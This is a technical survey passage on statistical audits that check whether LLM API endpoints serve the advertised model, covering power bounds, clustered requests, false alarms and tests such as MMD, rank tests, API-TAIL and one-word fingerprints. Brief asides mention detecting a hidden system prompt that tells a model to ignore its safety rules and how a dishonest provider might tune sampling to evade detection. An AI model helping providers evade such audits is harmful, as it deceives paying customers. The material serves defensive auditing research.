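An auditor who assumes nothing about the form of the deviations can need far more data if she wants to tolerate all of them up to a given size. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) considers distributions over $k$ possible outcomes. Distinguishing an exact match from a distribution that is far away takes a number of samples proportional to $\sqrt{k}$. If the auditor also wants to accept deviations up to half the size she is trying to detect, she needs a number proportional to $k/\log k$. For one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256, these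 expressions give about 358 and 10,900, before constant factors. These are worst-case results, and an actual audit should need fewer samples because a language model usually puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

### The limit on power

A better statistic can recover some of the lost power, but only up to a limit that depends on how similar the substitute's outputs are to those of a legitimate deployment. The relevant measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under two distributions:

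$$d(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

In the earlier example with three possible tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the top token's probability from 72% to 57% and raises the other two, so the distance is 0.15. If a test uses one token from this position, the rates at which it flags the two temperatures can differ by at most 15 percentage points.

To apply this to an audit, let $P_c$ be the distribution of everything the auditor receives from legitimate deployment $c$, and $Q$ the distribution of what she receives from the substitute. Flagging the endpoint is an event, so its probabilities under the two distributions can differ by at most $d(P_c,Q)$. If the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$ for every legitimate deployment, then

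$$Q(\text{flag}) \le P_c(\text{flag}) + d(P_c,Q) \le \alpha + d(P_c,Q)$$

This holds for each legitimate deployment, so the one closest to the substitute sets the limit:

$$\text{power} \le \alpha + \min_c d(P_c,Q)$$

If the false-positive rate is 5% and the smallest distance between the substitute's output distribution and that of any legitimate deployment is 0.2, no test can have more than 25% power. The distance is measured over all the outputs in the audit, so it usually grows as the auditor sends more requests. It stays at zero if a legitimate deployment produces exactly the same distribution of outputs as the substitute.

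Partial substitution limits power in a more obvious way. If the provider diverts each request independently with probability $\rho$, there is a probability of $(1-\rho)^N$ that it diverts none of the auditor's $N$ requests. In that case, the auditor sees only honest outputs and flags the endpoint with a probability of at most $\alpha$. Even a perfect detector of individual diverted answers therefore satisfies

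$$\text{power} \le 1-(1-\rho)^N(1-\alpha)$$

If the provider diverts 1% of requests and $\alpha$ is 5%, the limit is 43% with 50 requests and 87% with 200.

Mixtures of legitimate deployments can restrict power further. In another invented example, one legitimate deployment answers "yes" to a certain question 90% of the time, a second does so 10% of the time, and the substitute does so 50% of the time. A test that uses a single answer flags the substitute with a probability exactly equal to the average of its false-positive rates on the two legitimate deployments. Its power therefore can't exceed the higher of those two rates, even though the substitute's distance from each deployment is 0.4.

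With 100 answers, the auditor could easily tell about 50 yeses from about 90 or 10. But if an honest provider splits its requests randomly and evenly between the two kinds of server, it also answers "yes" 50% of the time, and even a million answers to this question would not help. An auditor who tests each GPU type separately may therefore also need to include endpoints with mixed hardware in her set.

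*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) explains the general result, which Charles Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Lucien Le Cam. A test's total error here is its highest false-positive rate over the legitimate deployments plus its highest probability of missing a substitute. The lowest total error that any test can achieve is 1 minus the smallest distance between a mixture of legitimate deployments and a mixture of substitutes. The theorem has a technical condition, which text of limited length from a finite vocabulary satisfies. The lowest total error may occur at a false-positive rate that no auditor would accept, so the power achievable at a 5% false-positive rate is often well below the limit the theorem implies.

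### Requests that share a server

The usual formulas treat requests as independent, but requests that reach the same server share its hardware, software and any faults. If each server handles $m$ of the auditor's requests and the scores of two requests on the same server have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average is larger than under independence by a factor of

$$D = 1+(m-1)r$$

Suppose an auditor sends 200 requests spread evenly over ten servers, with an invented correlation of 0.1. The factor is 2.9, so the 200 requests carry as much information as 69 independent ones. If she ignores the correlation and uses the 5% threshold, her actual false-positive rate is 17%. The rate rises to 36% if all 200 requests go to one server, which can happen when routing is "sticky", as it was at Anthropic. With this correlation, requests to a single server never carry more information than ten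 independent requests, however many she sends.

Simulations in general statistics show errors of similar size. In *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020), tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% rejected true null hypotheses up to 14% of the time when they did not account for grouping in the data. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) reports false-positive rates of 38% to 49% for a standard regression test when all members of a group shared a random error.

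Tokens within one answer also depend on each other, so *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* counts API calls rather than tokens, although it still assumes separate calls are independent. To measure their detection rates, Karvonen and colleagues drew tokens at random from the answers to 2,000 prompts, so a batch of 1,000 tokens came from hundreds of answers. An auditor who takes 1,000 tokens from two long answers probably has less evidence than those detection rates suggest.

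Permutation tests, which shuffle the labels of the endpoint's and the reference's outputs, have the same problem. They need the outputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. If every reference output comes from one GPU and every endpoint output from another, swapping them can change that distribution even when the weights are the same. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) bounds the resulting error for regression models by the total variation distance between the distributions of the original and reordered data, which is zero when the data are exchangeable. Simulating the null hypothesis with fresh samples from the reference GPU also fails to account for differences between GPUs.

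*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures how often tests flag a model that has the same weights as the reference but runs on a different GPU. For each of three models, the reference ran on one A6000 and the tested copy ran on an A100. With a nominal error rate of 5% and 500 repetitions, the paper's own test, which ranks each endpoint answer among 100 reference answers, flagged the A100 in 5.8% to 9.4% of cases. Gao and colleagues' test, with shuffled labels, flagged it in 8.4% to 14.2%.

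Zhu and colleagues treat any rate below 50% as agreement, so they conclude that the tests correctly confirmed the deployments were equivalent. But for two of the models, the test with shuffled labels flagged the honest A100 deployment more often than an endpoint that used an 8-bit version of the model. For Gemma, the rates were 8.4% for the A100 and 4.3% for the 8-bit endpoint, and for Mistral they were 13.8% and 9.0%. The 8-bit figures are averages over all possible shares of diverted requests.

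Shuffling whole servers or sessions instead of individual answers preserves the dependence within each group, but it requires several groups. With one group on each side, the only other split is the mirror image, which gives the same distance, so the p-value is always 100%. With three groups on each side, there are 20 possible splits, and the p-value can't be lower than 10% because the actual split and its mirror image always give the same distance. With four on each side, there are 70 splits and the minimum is 2.9%. The auditor also has to assume that the provider's servers vary in the same way as her own, which she can't check from the outside.

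### Many tests and rare cheating

A 5% false-positive rate per test produces many false alarms when an auditor runs many tests. Testing 189 endpoints every hour takes 4,536 tests a day, and about 227 of them would produce false alarms if every endpoint served the advertised model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored that many endpoints hourly in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, and raised an alarm only when a result was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

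The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false alarm in a day at 5%, the auditor would have to run each test at a false-positive rate of 0.0011%. In the earlier normal model, this raises the threshold from 1.645 to 4.24 standard errors and requires about four times as much data for 80% power. The correction works even if the tests are dependent, but not if the null hypothesis is wrong. An honest endpoint with an offset of four standard errors would still exceed the stricter threshold 41% of the time.

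The same arithmetic applies within one audit if a single suspicious answer is enough to flag the provider. Guo and colleagues describe a check that never flags an honest answer and catches only 1% of dishonest ones. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, checking 3,000 requests has a 95% chance of catching the provider. But if the check also flagged 0.1% of honest answers, an honest provider would have a 95% chance of being flagged over the same number of requests. To keep that probability at 5%, the check could flag no more than about one honest answer in 58,000.

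Whether an alarm is likely to be right also depends on how common substitution is. Out of 1,000 endpoints, suppose 50 substitute, and let the test have a power of 0.69 and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags about 35 of the 50 substituting endpoints and about 48 of the 950 honest ones, so only 42% of its alarms are right. The table shows this percentage for other assumptions, with the power unchanged:

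| Endpoints that substitute | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 58% |
| 5% | 42% | 88% |
| 20% | 78% | 97% |

A stricter threshold usually lowers the power too. In the normal model, reducing the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would cut the power from 0.69 to 0.33. If 5% of endpoints were substituting models, 78% of alarms would then be correct, compared with 88% if the power had stayed at 0.69. The 88% figure is still realistic in some cases. In one of its main settings, *API-TAIL* had a power of 0.69 and flagged each ordinary honest endpoint in at most 0.2% of audits.

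Repeating the test after an alarm removes most false alarms if the errors in the two audits are independent. In the example with a 5% false-positive rate, 91% of endpoints that fail both audits would be substituting, compared with 42% of those that fail one. But the 5% could also consist of honest endpoints whose hardware or template triggers the test every time. These would all fail again, while the test would catch only 69% of the substituting endpoints it caught the first time. The proportion of correct alarms would then fall from 42% to 33%.

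### Which differences can the auditor remove?

Sending more requests reduces the effect of random sampling. It also reduces the effect of server load if the auditor spreads the requests over different times and servers and uses a score in which positive and negative errors cancel. It doesn't remove a constant offset caused by the GPU type, the kernels, the chat template or a penalty.

The auditor can remove these offsets if she knows and can reproduce the provider's hardware, software versions and settings. She may be able to estimate a few settings, such as the temperature, from the outputs, but usually not the GPU type or the kernel versions. If honest providers disclose their setups, she can test each provider against a matching reference and avoid most false alarms.

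Disclosure helps less against a provider that lies, because it can claim whichever legitimate setup produces outputs closest to those of its substitute. The power of the auditor's test is then at most $\alpha + \min_c d(P_c,Q)$, the same limit as without disclosure. The auditor may still get closer to that limit, because she can design the test for the one claimed setup instead of for every legitimate setup.

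Whether the variation is irreducible therefore depends on what the auditor can observe and which deployments she accepts as legitimate. If she also receives logprobs, the distance between the substitute and each legitimate deployment can grow but not shrink, because she could always ignore the logprobs. If she stops accepting 4-bit weights as legitimate, the distance between the substitute and the nearest legitimate deployment may grow too. Even the numerical noise looks random to her mostly because she can't see the other requests on the server.

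## What can a test detect from text alone?

An auditor who sees only text can usually tell when an endpoint answers every request with a model other than the advertised one, and often when it serves 4-bit weights. Eight-bit weights are much harder to detect, and so is a provider who sends only a small share of requests to another model. Some tests flag any change of temperature, even a legitimate one, while others adjust for it.

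### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues treat an audit as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and the reference deployment, collects several answers to each, and measures how far apart the two sets are. Their measure, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), needs a function $k$ that scores how similar two answers are. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the reference and $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the endpoint, all to the same prompt, then

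$$\text{MMD} = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

The result is zero if the endpoint and the reference produce the same distribution of answers.

For $k$, they count the positions at which two answers contain the same token. This is the *Hamming kernel*, named after a distance that counts the positions at which two strings differ. For answers of one token, the MMD is simply the sum of the squared differences in probability, $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$. In the earlier example with three possible tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 gives

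$$(0.72-0.57)^2 + (0.27-0.35)^2 + (0.013-0.078)^2 \approx 0.033$$

For longer answers, the test adds up these sums over all positions. It compares how often each token appears at each position but ignores which tokens occur together, so it can't detect models that differ only in those combinations. But it needs far fewer answers than a test that looks for identical texts, because two long answers are rarely identical. The auditor finds the threshold by repeatedly drawing two samples from the reference and recording how much they differ by chance.

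Gao and colleagues tried the test on 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. They took an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, at a temperature of 1. The altered models had 4-bit, 8-bit or FP16 weights instead of FP32, or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-generated. The median power was 77.4%, but it depended heavily on the model:

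| Model | Power against 4-bit weights | Power against 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The false-positive rate was between 4% and 7%, so the test had almost no power against the 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma.

Power to distinguish FP16 from FP32 was also low. This suits an auditor who accepts both, but the two sets of samples may differ by more than rounding. Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of the HumanEval programming problems in FP32 and only 39% in FP16, and rounding alone is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap. The samples came from several GPU types and two software libraries, so another difference in the setup may be responsible.

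The test doesn't distinguish a change in settings from a change in model. When only the temperature changed, from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, it flagged the model 97% to 100% of the time. The auditor therefore has to match the provider's settings before testing. Gao and colleagues did this for chat templates by comparing the number of prompt tokens each API reported with the number in their own version. The counts for the default Llama 3.1 template, which includes the current date, didn't match, but the counts for the older Llama 3 template did, so they used that one.

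### The audit of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that served four Llama models and were run by nine companies. Under the two-precision rule described earlier, a test flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both FP32 and FP16, with each p-value below 1%. To make chance results less likely, they repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the tests flagged it. They tested the two 8B models on Wikipedia, code and chat prompts, and the two 70B models on Wikipedia only. Each test cost less than a dollar on every endpoint.

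All four endpoints from Amazon and all four from Perplexity failed the audit, as did two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra, Together, Replicate and Anyscale passed, even though Together had disclosed that it quantized its models.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a small model is not running with 8-bit weights. In simulations of the complete audit, the test always flagged the 4-bit versions of all four models. It flagged the 8-bit versions of the 70B models at least 92% of the time, but those of the 8B models 0% and 12% of the time. The two-precision rule weakened the test, and so did comparing answers character by character, which was necessary because APIs return text instead of tokens.

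A failed test doesn't identify the cause either. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its sample answers varied less than the reference's, which could come from a lower temperature or a stricter cutoff. But Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B endpoint solved only 6% of HumanEval problems, compared with 67% for the reference, and a small change in sampling would not explain that gap. A different model, a faulty template or some other serving fault would each fit these results.

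### Ranking one answer per prompt

A provider could easily notice an auditor asking the same question ten times and send those requests to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test avoids this repetition. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once, then generates 100 answers to each prompt with her own reference model.

The tester scores every answer by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks in the reference model's list, where the most likely token at each position has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. For example, an answer with token ranks of 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores $(\ln 3)/4 \approx 0.27$. Of the five scores that Zhu and colleagues compared, this one separated models best.

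Next, she finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers:

$$r = \frac{(\text{reference answers with a lower score}) + U \times (\text{ties})}{100}$$

Here $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint matches the reference, the 100 values of $r$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a cheaper model tends to choose tokens that the reference ranks lower, too many values will be near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how uneven the values are.

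Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from 0% to 100% and reported the average power over all shares. With a 5% false-positive rate, a test that couldn't detect substitution at all would have an average power of about 0.05.

| Model | Rank test, 4-bit | Rank test, 8-bit | MMD test, 4-bit | MMD test, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
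| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

For Gemma and Mistral, the rank test had essentially no power to detect 8-bit weights. More text from the endpoint might help, but these experiments used answers of at most 30 tokens. The test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

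The rank test is less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. Hugging Face's API for Mistral left out the space at the start of each answer. The omission shifted every character by one position, so the MMD test flagged the endpoint 100% of the time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The rank test flagged the endpoint 19% of the time without the correction.

Neither test adjusts for sampling settings. The rank test detected changes in temperature and top-p more often than the MMD test did. Zhu and colleagues consider this desirable when customers can choose those settings, but it is a drawback when the provider legitimately sets them. Zhu and colleagues' 50% cutoff for declaring a deviation is generous. They count Nebius's Gemma endpoint as equivalent to the reference although the test flagged it 31% of the time, about five times as often as it flagged their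 own A100.

### Classifiers, questions and benchmarks

Another test is to train a classifier to recognize a model's text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish each of four models from its FP8 or 8-bit integer version, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. In an earlier study, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart, and about 80% accurate for larger and smaller models in one series.

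This is consistent with the MMD test's success with some 8-bit models, because the classifier judges each answer separately, while the MMD test combines hundreds of them. Suppose a classifier labels 51% of quantized answers and 49% of original ones as quantized, so it is right 51% of the time. It would be almost useless for a single answer, but with about 3,900 answers, an auditor could use it to detect quantization with 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate. The experiments were too small to show whether the classifiers beat chance by one percentage point.

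Asking the endpoint to identify itself works even less well. In Cai and colleagues' tests, models usually gave their family name and developer, which are the same for the original and a quantized version. When asked for their size or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden system prompt can also instruct a model to claim another identity.

Benchmark scores changed little with FP8 weights. Llama-3-8B's score on grade-school math fell from 65.4% to 61.6%, but the original model's score had a standard deviation of 4.7 points between runs. A provider who hides the temperature can also blame a lower score on that setting.

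### Why partial substitution is so hard to detect

Cai and colleagues also mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter models with answers from their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate.

The formula for the MMD explains much of this decline. The test compares average features of the two sets of answers. If the provider diverts a share $\rho$ of requests, the average moves only a fraction $\rho$ of the way toward the substitute, and the MMD squares that movement:

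$$\text{MMD}_{\text{mixed}} = \rho^2 \times \text{MMD}_{\text{full}}$$

With 20% diverted, the distance is 4% of its value under full substitution, so the auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers for the same power. With 10% diverted, the distance is 1% of that value, and the auditor would need roughly 100 times as many. The rank test has the same problem because its measure of unevenness also grows with the square of $\rho$.

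An auditor can do better by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would almost never write. The number of these answers grows in proportion to the diverted share $\rho$, so halving $\rho$ roughly doubles the number of requests she needs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found this pattern in random-digit experiments with commercial models. About 64 requests were enough to separate honest endpoints from those that diverted 5%, 32 for 10%, and 16 for 20%. These figures are medians for reaching an AUC of 0.95, and an audit with a fixed false-positive rate needs more requests.

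The paper's audit, IRIS, used 80 requests per test. When 30% of them went to another model, it detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. But this average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that could be told apart in earlier samples. Many of the other 54 pairs were close relatives, such as two Qwen3 models, and a provider might choose a cheaper relative as the substitute. IRIS also flagged most pairs of providers that served the same open model, so its low false-positive rate applies only when an honest provider's outputs resemble the calibration samples.

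*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) extends the problem to conversations, where an intermediary can swap the model partway through. After eight turns, its audit detected 35% to 36% of sessions in which the intermediary had a 25% chance of replacing each later turn, and 78% to 79% when the chance was 50%. It also flagged 1% to 11% of honest sessions.

### Adjusting for temperature and counting outliers

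*API-TAIL*, published by TokenRhythm Technologies in October 2026, searches for individual odd answers while adjusting for legitimate settings. Its premise is that a provider's temperature or penalty setting affects all answers, while partial substitution adds a few that stand out from the rest.

The auditor sends 200 different prompts and runs each answer through the reference model in a single pass. For the token at position $t$, she computes the *surprisal* $s_t$, which is the logprob with its sign reversed. She also computes the average $H_t$ and the variance $\sigma_t^2$ that the surprisal would have if the token came from the reference's own probabilities at temperature $T$. The score of an answer is

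$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

The score measures, in standard deviations, how much more surprising the answer is than expected from the reference model. Subtracting $H_t$ keeps the score from rising just because a creative prompt allows many possible words.

In the three-token example at a temperature of 1, the average surprisal is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.61. If all 30 positions of an answer had these probabilities, the total surprisal would average 19.3 with a standard deviation of 3.4. An answer with 19 A's, seven B's and four C's has a total of 32.8, so its score is 4.0. With one more A and one fewer C, the score would be 2.8. A few unlikely tokens can therefore make an answer stand out even if the rest is ordinary.

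#### Alignment

The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so she tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. If an honest provider uses a temperature of 0.8, the answers look too predictable when she scores them at 1, but their scores sum to nearly zero at about 0.8. The fitted value also absorbs part of the effect of cutoffs, penalties and system prompts, although these don't act exactly like a temperature.

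Likelihood scores need some adjustment for temperature. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, a score based on the reference's likelihoods flagged every session in which only the temperature had changed. When *API-TAIL* fixed the temperature at 1 instead of fitting it, the threshold had to cover all legitimate temperatures at once, and power fell to zero in three of the four main settings.

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a temperature, chooses the value that makes the returned text most probable. It gives more weight to answers whose surprisal varies more, such as long ones. *API-TAIL* weights every answer equally because it later counts answers. The two methods choose almost the same temperature, but under penalties and system prompts, equal weighting leaves fewer honest answers with high scores. On long Qwen answers, this lowered the threshold from 10 outliers to 5 and raised the power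 from 6% to 69%.

#### The threshold

After alignment, the auditor counts the answers with a score above 3. If the scores were exactly normal, an average of about 0.3 out of 200 honest answers would exceed 3. Real settings produce more, so she finds the threshold by generating answers under each legitimate configuration and applying the largest-percentile rule described earlier.

The pool includes several temperatures and cutoffs, a default system prompt, and versions with FP8 and 4-bit integer weights. Five configurations have a presence penalty, a repetition penalty, or both. The resulting thresholds range from 5 to 8 outliers per 200 answers, and the auditor flags an endpoint that exceeds the threshold.

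TokenRhythm tested the method on 26 ordinary endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter. The highest false-positive rate was 6.9%, for a Gemma endpoint with FP8 weights and long answers. The rule guarantees at most 5% for configurations in the pool, so that endpoint must differ somewhat from all of them. The rate was still below the study's limit of 10%, and on most endpoints it was below 0.5%.

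The study then simulated providers that divert 10% of 200 requests. The diverted answers came from real APIs, while the others came from a local copy of the advertised model. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were generated at a fixed temperature. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and were generated with the default settings.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
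|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

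Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 cases. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges, and scoring the long answers took about eight minutes on one GPU. Two earlier tests, the MMD and rank tests, detected nothing on this pool. Both are very sensitive to temperature, so a threshold high enough to accept every temperature in the pool is too high to detect a small share of foreign answers. In a separate check, the MMD test had ten answers per prompt, as its designers intended, and a smaller pool of 11 configurations. It still detected neither of two substitutes, even when they supplied 25% of the answers.

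#### Where the method fails

All three weak results in the table involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model at the same size. When the developer's own platform supplied the long answers, power never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of 400 requests were diverted. Yet the test detected the same release from another provider 69% of the time with only 10% of requests diverted. If both served Qwen3.6-27B, the difference comes from how they served it. The test may therefore have detected the other provider's settings as much as its model. A dishonest provider could perhaps exploit this by changing the substitute's sampling settings so that it produces fewer unlikely tokens.

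Temperature alignment can also hide part of the evidence. With 10% substitution on short Qwen answers, the fitted temperature rose from 0.498 to 0.567, which made the substitute model's answers look less unusual. TokenRhythm didn't test substitution rates above 25%. If a provider replaced the model completely, the procedure would center the scores on the substitute's answers, and a test designed for full substitution might work better.

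Endpoints with 4-bit floating-point (FP4) weights mostly pass the test. On short answers, it flagged them at most 1.3% of the time. On long answers, it never flagged the three Qwen endpoints but flagged the five Gemma endpoints at rates from 2% to 53%. The higher rates don't necessarily come from quantization, because four of the five Gemma endpoints also ignored the requested temperature, and the one with the highest rate added its own system prompt. The only Gemma endpoint with FP4 weights and no other known peculiarity had a rate of 13.5%. Another Gemma endpoint, which ignored the temperature and didn't list its precision, had almost the same rate, 13.4%.

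The results also depend on whether the auditor's pool includes the settings the provider uses. The 27% false-positive rate on the Qwen developer's own endpoint, mentioned earlier, fell to 3.5% when the pool included penalty configurations. An auditor can add penalties once she knows providers use them, but she can't be sure her pool covers the next provider's settings.

The method works only for open models because it needs the reference model's probability for every token in the vocabulary. When TokenRhythm used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, power on long Qwen answers fell from 69% to 8%. Much of the evidence evidently comes from tokens to which the advertised model assigns very low probability.

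### Fingerprints from single words

An auditor of a closed model can't compute such scores but can still compare answers. Bruckner asks for one word at a time: a random number, letter, word, color, animal or city, a favorite number or color, or a coin flip. He asks in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for 40 combinations of task and language. When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47.

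To compare two endpoints, Bruckner uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It averages how far each of two distributions $p$ and $q$ is from their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Averaged over the 40 combinations, the median distances among 165 models were:

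| Comparison | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model at two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

The first distance is mostly due to chance, because each half had only about 15 answers per combination. Changing the provider increases the distance, but usually much less than changing the model does. With all 40 combinations, Bruckner's test has an *equal error rate* of 7.3%: at a suitable threshold, it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of different ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, the rate is 10.6%. These rates apply when the reference comes from the same mix of providers. Against a reference from a different provider, the AUC falls from 0.971 to 0.880.

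That decline hides large differences between pairs of providers. Ten of 34 pairs that supposedly served the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The typical distance between different models is 0.463, so Bruckner overstates the result when he writes that these ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. One of his notable cases, GPT-4 on Azure and on OpenAI's own API, had a distance of 0.392. An auditor who used the 5% cutoff would accept only one in 20 pairs of different models, but would also flag 29% of the supposedly same-model pairs. Some of the flagged pairs may involve real substitution, but the fingerprints can't show which.

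There is less evidence on temperature. Bruckner sampled only at temperatures of 1 and 0, so intermediate temperatures remain untested. At 0, 90.4% of the combinations gave the same answer on all repetitions within one provider, and 84.5% did when he pooled providers. Greedy answers are therefore fairly stable, although providers sometimes differ. But a fingerprint taken at one temperature may not be valid at another. In a typical combination, the most common answer makes up 71% of responses at a temperature of 1. If an endpoint ignored the requested temperature and always gave that answer, the distance would be 0.16 even if the probabilities were known exactly.

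Bruckner argues that quantization should also change the fingerprint, but he ran no controlled test of this. He also excluded models that always reason before they answer, because their final word comes from a different process than a direct reply.

The method can still reveal unexpected similarities between models. Palmyra X5, which its developer Writer markets as its own model, had a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen model, about the same as the distance between two halves of one model's answers. This suggests that Palmyra is the Qwen model or a very close derivative, but comparing one-word answers can't show which.

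### Comparing the tests

An auditor currently has to choose between detecting quantization and tolerating legitimate settings. The MMD and rank tests can detect many 4-bit models, but they also react to a different temperature. *API-TAIL* tolerates most settings and detects small shares of answers from another model, but it usually misses 4-bit weights. The figures in the table come from different models and false-positive rules, so they are only a rough guide.

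| Test | Smallest change with good evidence of detection | Honest variation covered | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | 8-bit weights on 70B models, 4-bit weights on most smaller ones | FP32 and FP16, but the auditor has to match all settings | 250 per test |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | 4-bit weights, if the provider uses them for most requests | Some formatting and GPU differences, but no changes of settings | 100, plus 10,000 local answers |
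| Text classifiers (Cai and colleagues) | A different model, but not 8-bit weights | Not tested | 1 or more |
| Outlier count (*API-TAIL*) | 10% of requests diverted to most other models | Temperature, cutoffs, penalties, a default system prompt, FP8 and 4-bit integer weights | 200 |
| One-word answers (Bruckner) | A different model on all requests | Many but not all differences between providers | About 120 to 600 |
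| Random strings (*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*) | 30% of requests diverted to a distinguishable model | Small changes of temperature | 80 |

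## What do log probabilities and near ties add?

An auditor who receives logprobs can detect much smaller changes in an endpoint than she could from text, at a fraction of the cost. If the endpoint returns only text, she can get much of this sensitivity by using prompts for which the model's top two next tokens are nearly tied. Both methods also detect changes in the GPU or kernel, so they can show that an endpoint changed but not whether its model did.

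### More information per answer

Logprobs give the model's probabilities directly, whereas a sampled token is a single draw from them. In the earlier example with three tokens, suppose a change to the model raises the logits of B and C by 0.1. A's probability then falls from 72.1% to 70.1%. An auditor who sees only text would need about 1,900 answers before this shift amounted to two standard errors. Without numerical noise, a single response with logprobs would reveal it, because A's logprob would move from −0.33 to −0.36, B's from −1.33 to −1.26 and C's from −4.33 to −4.26. The response includes C's logprob even though the model picks C only about once in 75 draws.

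Most endpoints don't return log probabilities (logprobs). When Chauvin and colleagues requested them from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, 164 (23%) returned them, with between 5 and 20 per token. A provider's documentation doesn't guarantee access. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists documented limits of 20 logprobs for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen, but warns that some reasoning endpoints may restrict the option. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) got usable logprobs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but not from the other closed endpoints it tried.

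### Why an equality check fails

With exact arithmetic, two copies of a model would return identical logprobs, and an auditor could check whether the numbers match. Cai and colleagues ran the same chat prompts under greedy decoding in several versions of vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers library, on H100 and A100 GPUs, and plotted the logprobs of the first 20 tokens that the runs had in common. Even in this controlled setting, the values varied across software and hardware, including at early tokens. A check for equality would therefore flag honest providers.

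Cai and colleagues still consider logprobs the strongest software-based evidence, sensitive enough to reveal quantization. But they give no threshold or error rates, so an auditor can't use their experiment to decide how large a difference is suspicious. One threshold probably won't work for every model. In Karvonen and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, an honest endpoint with different software scored further from the reference than an endpoint with 4-bit weights.

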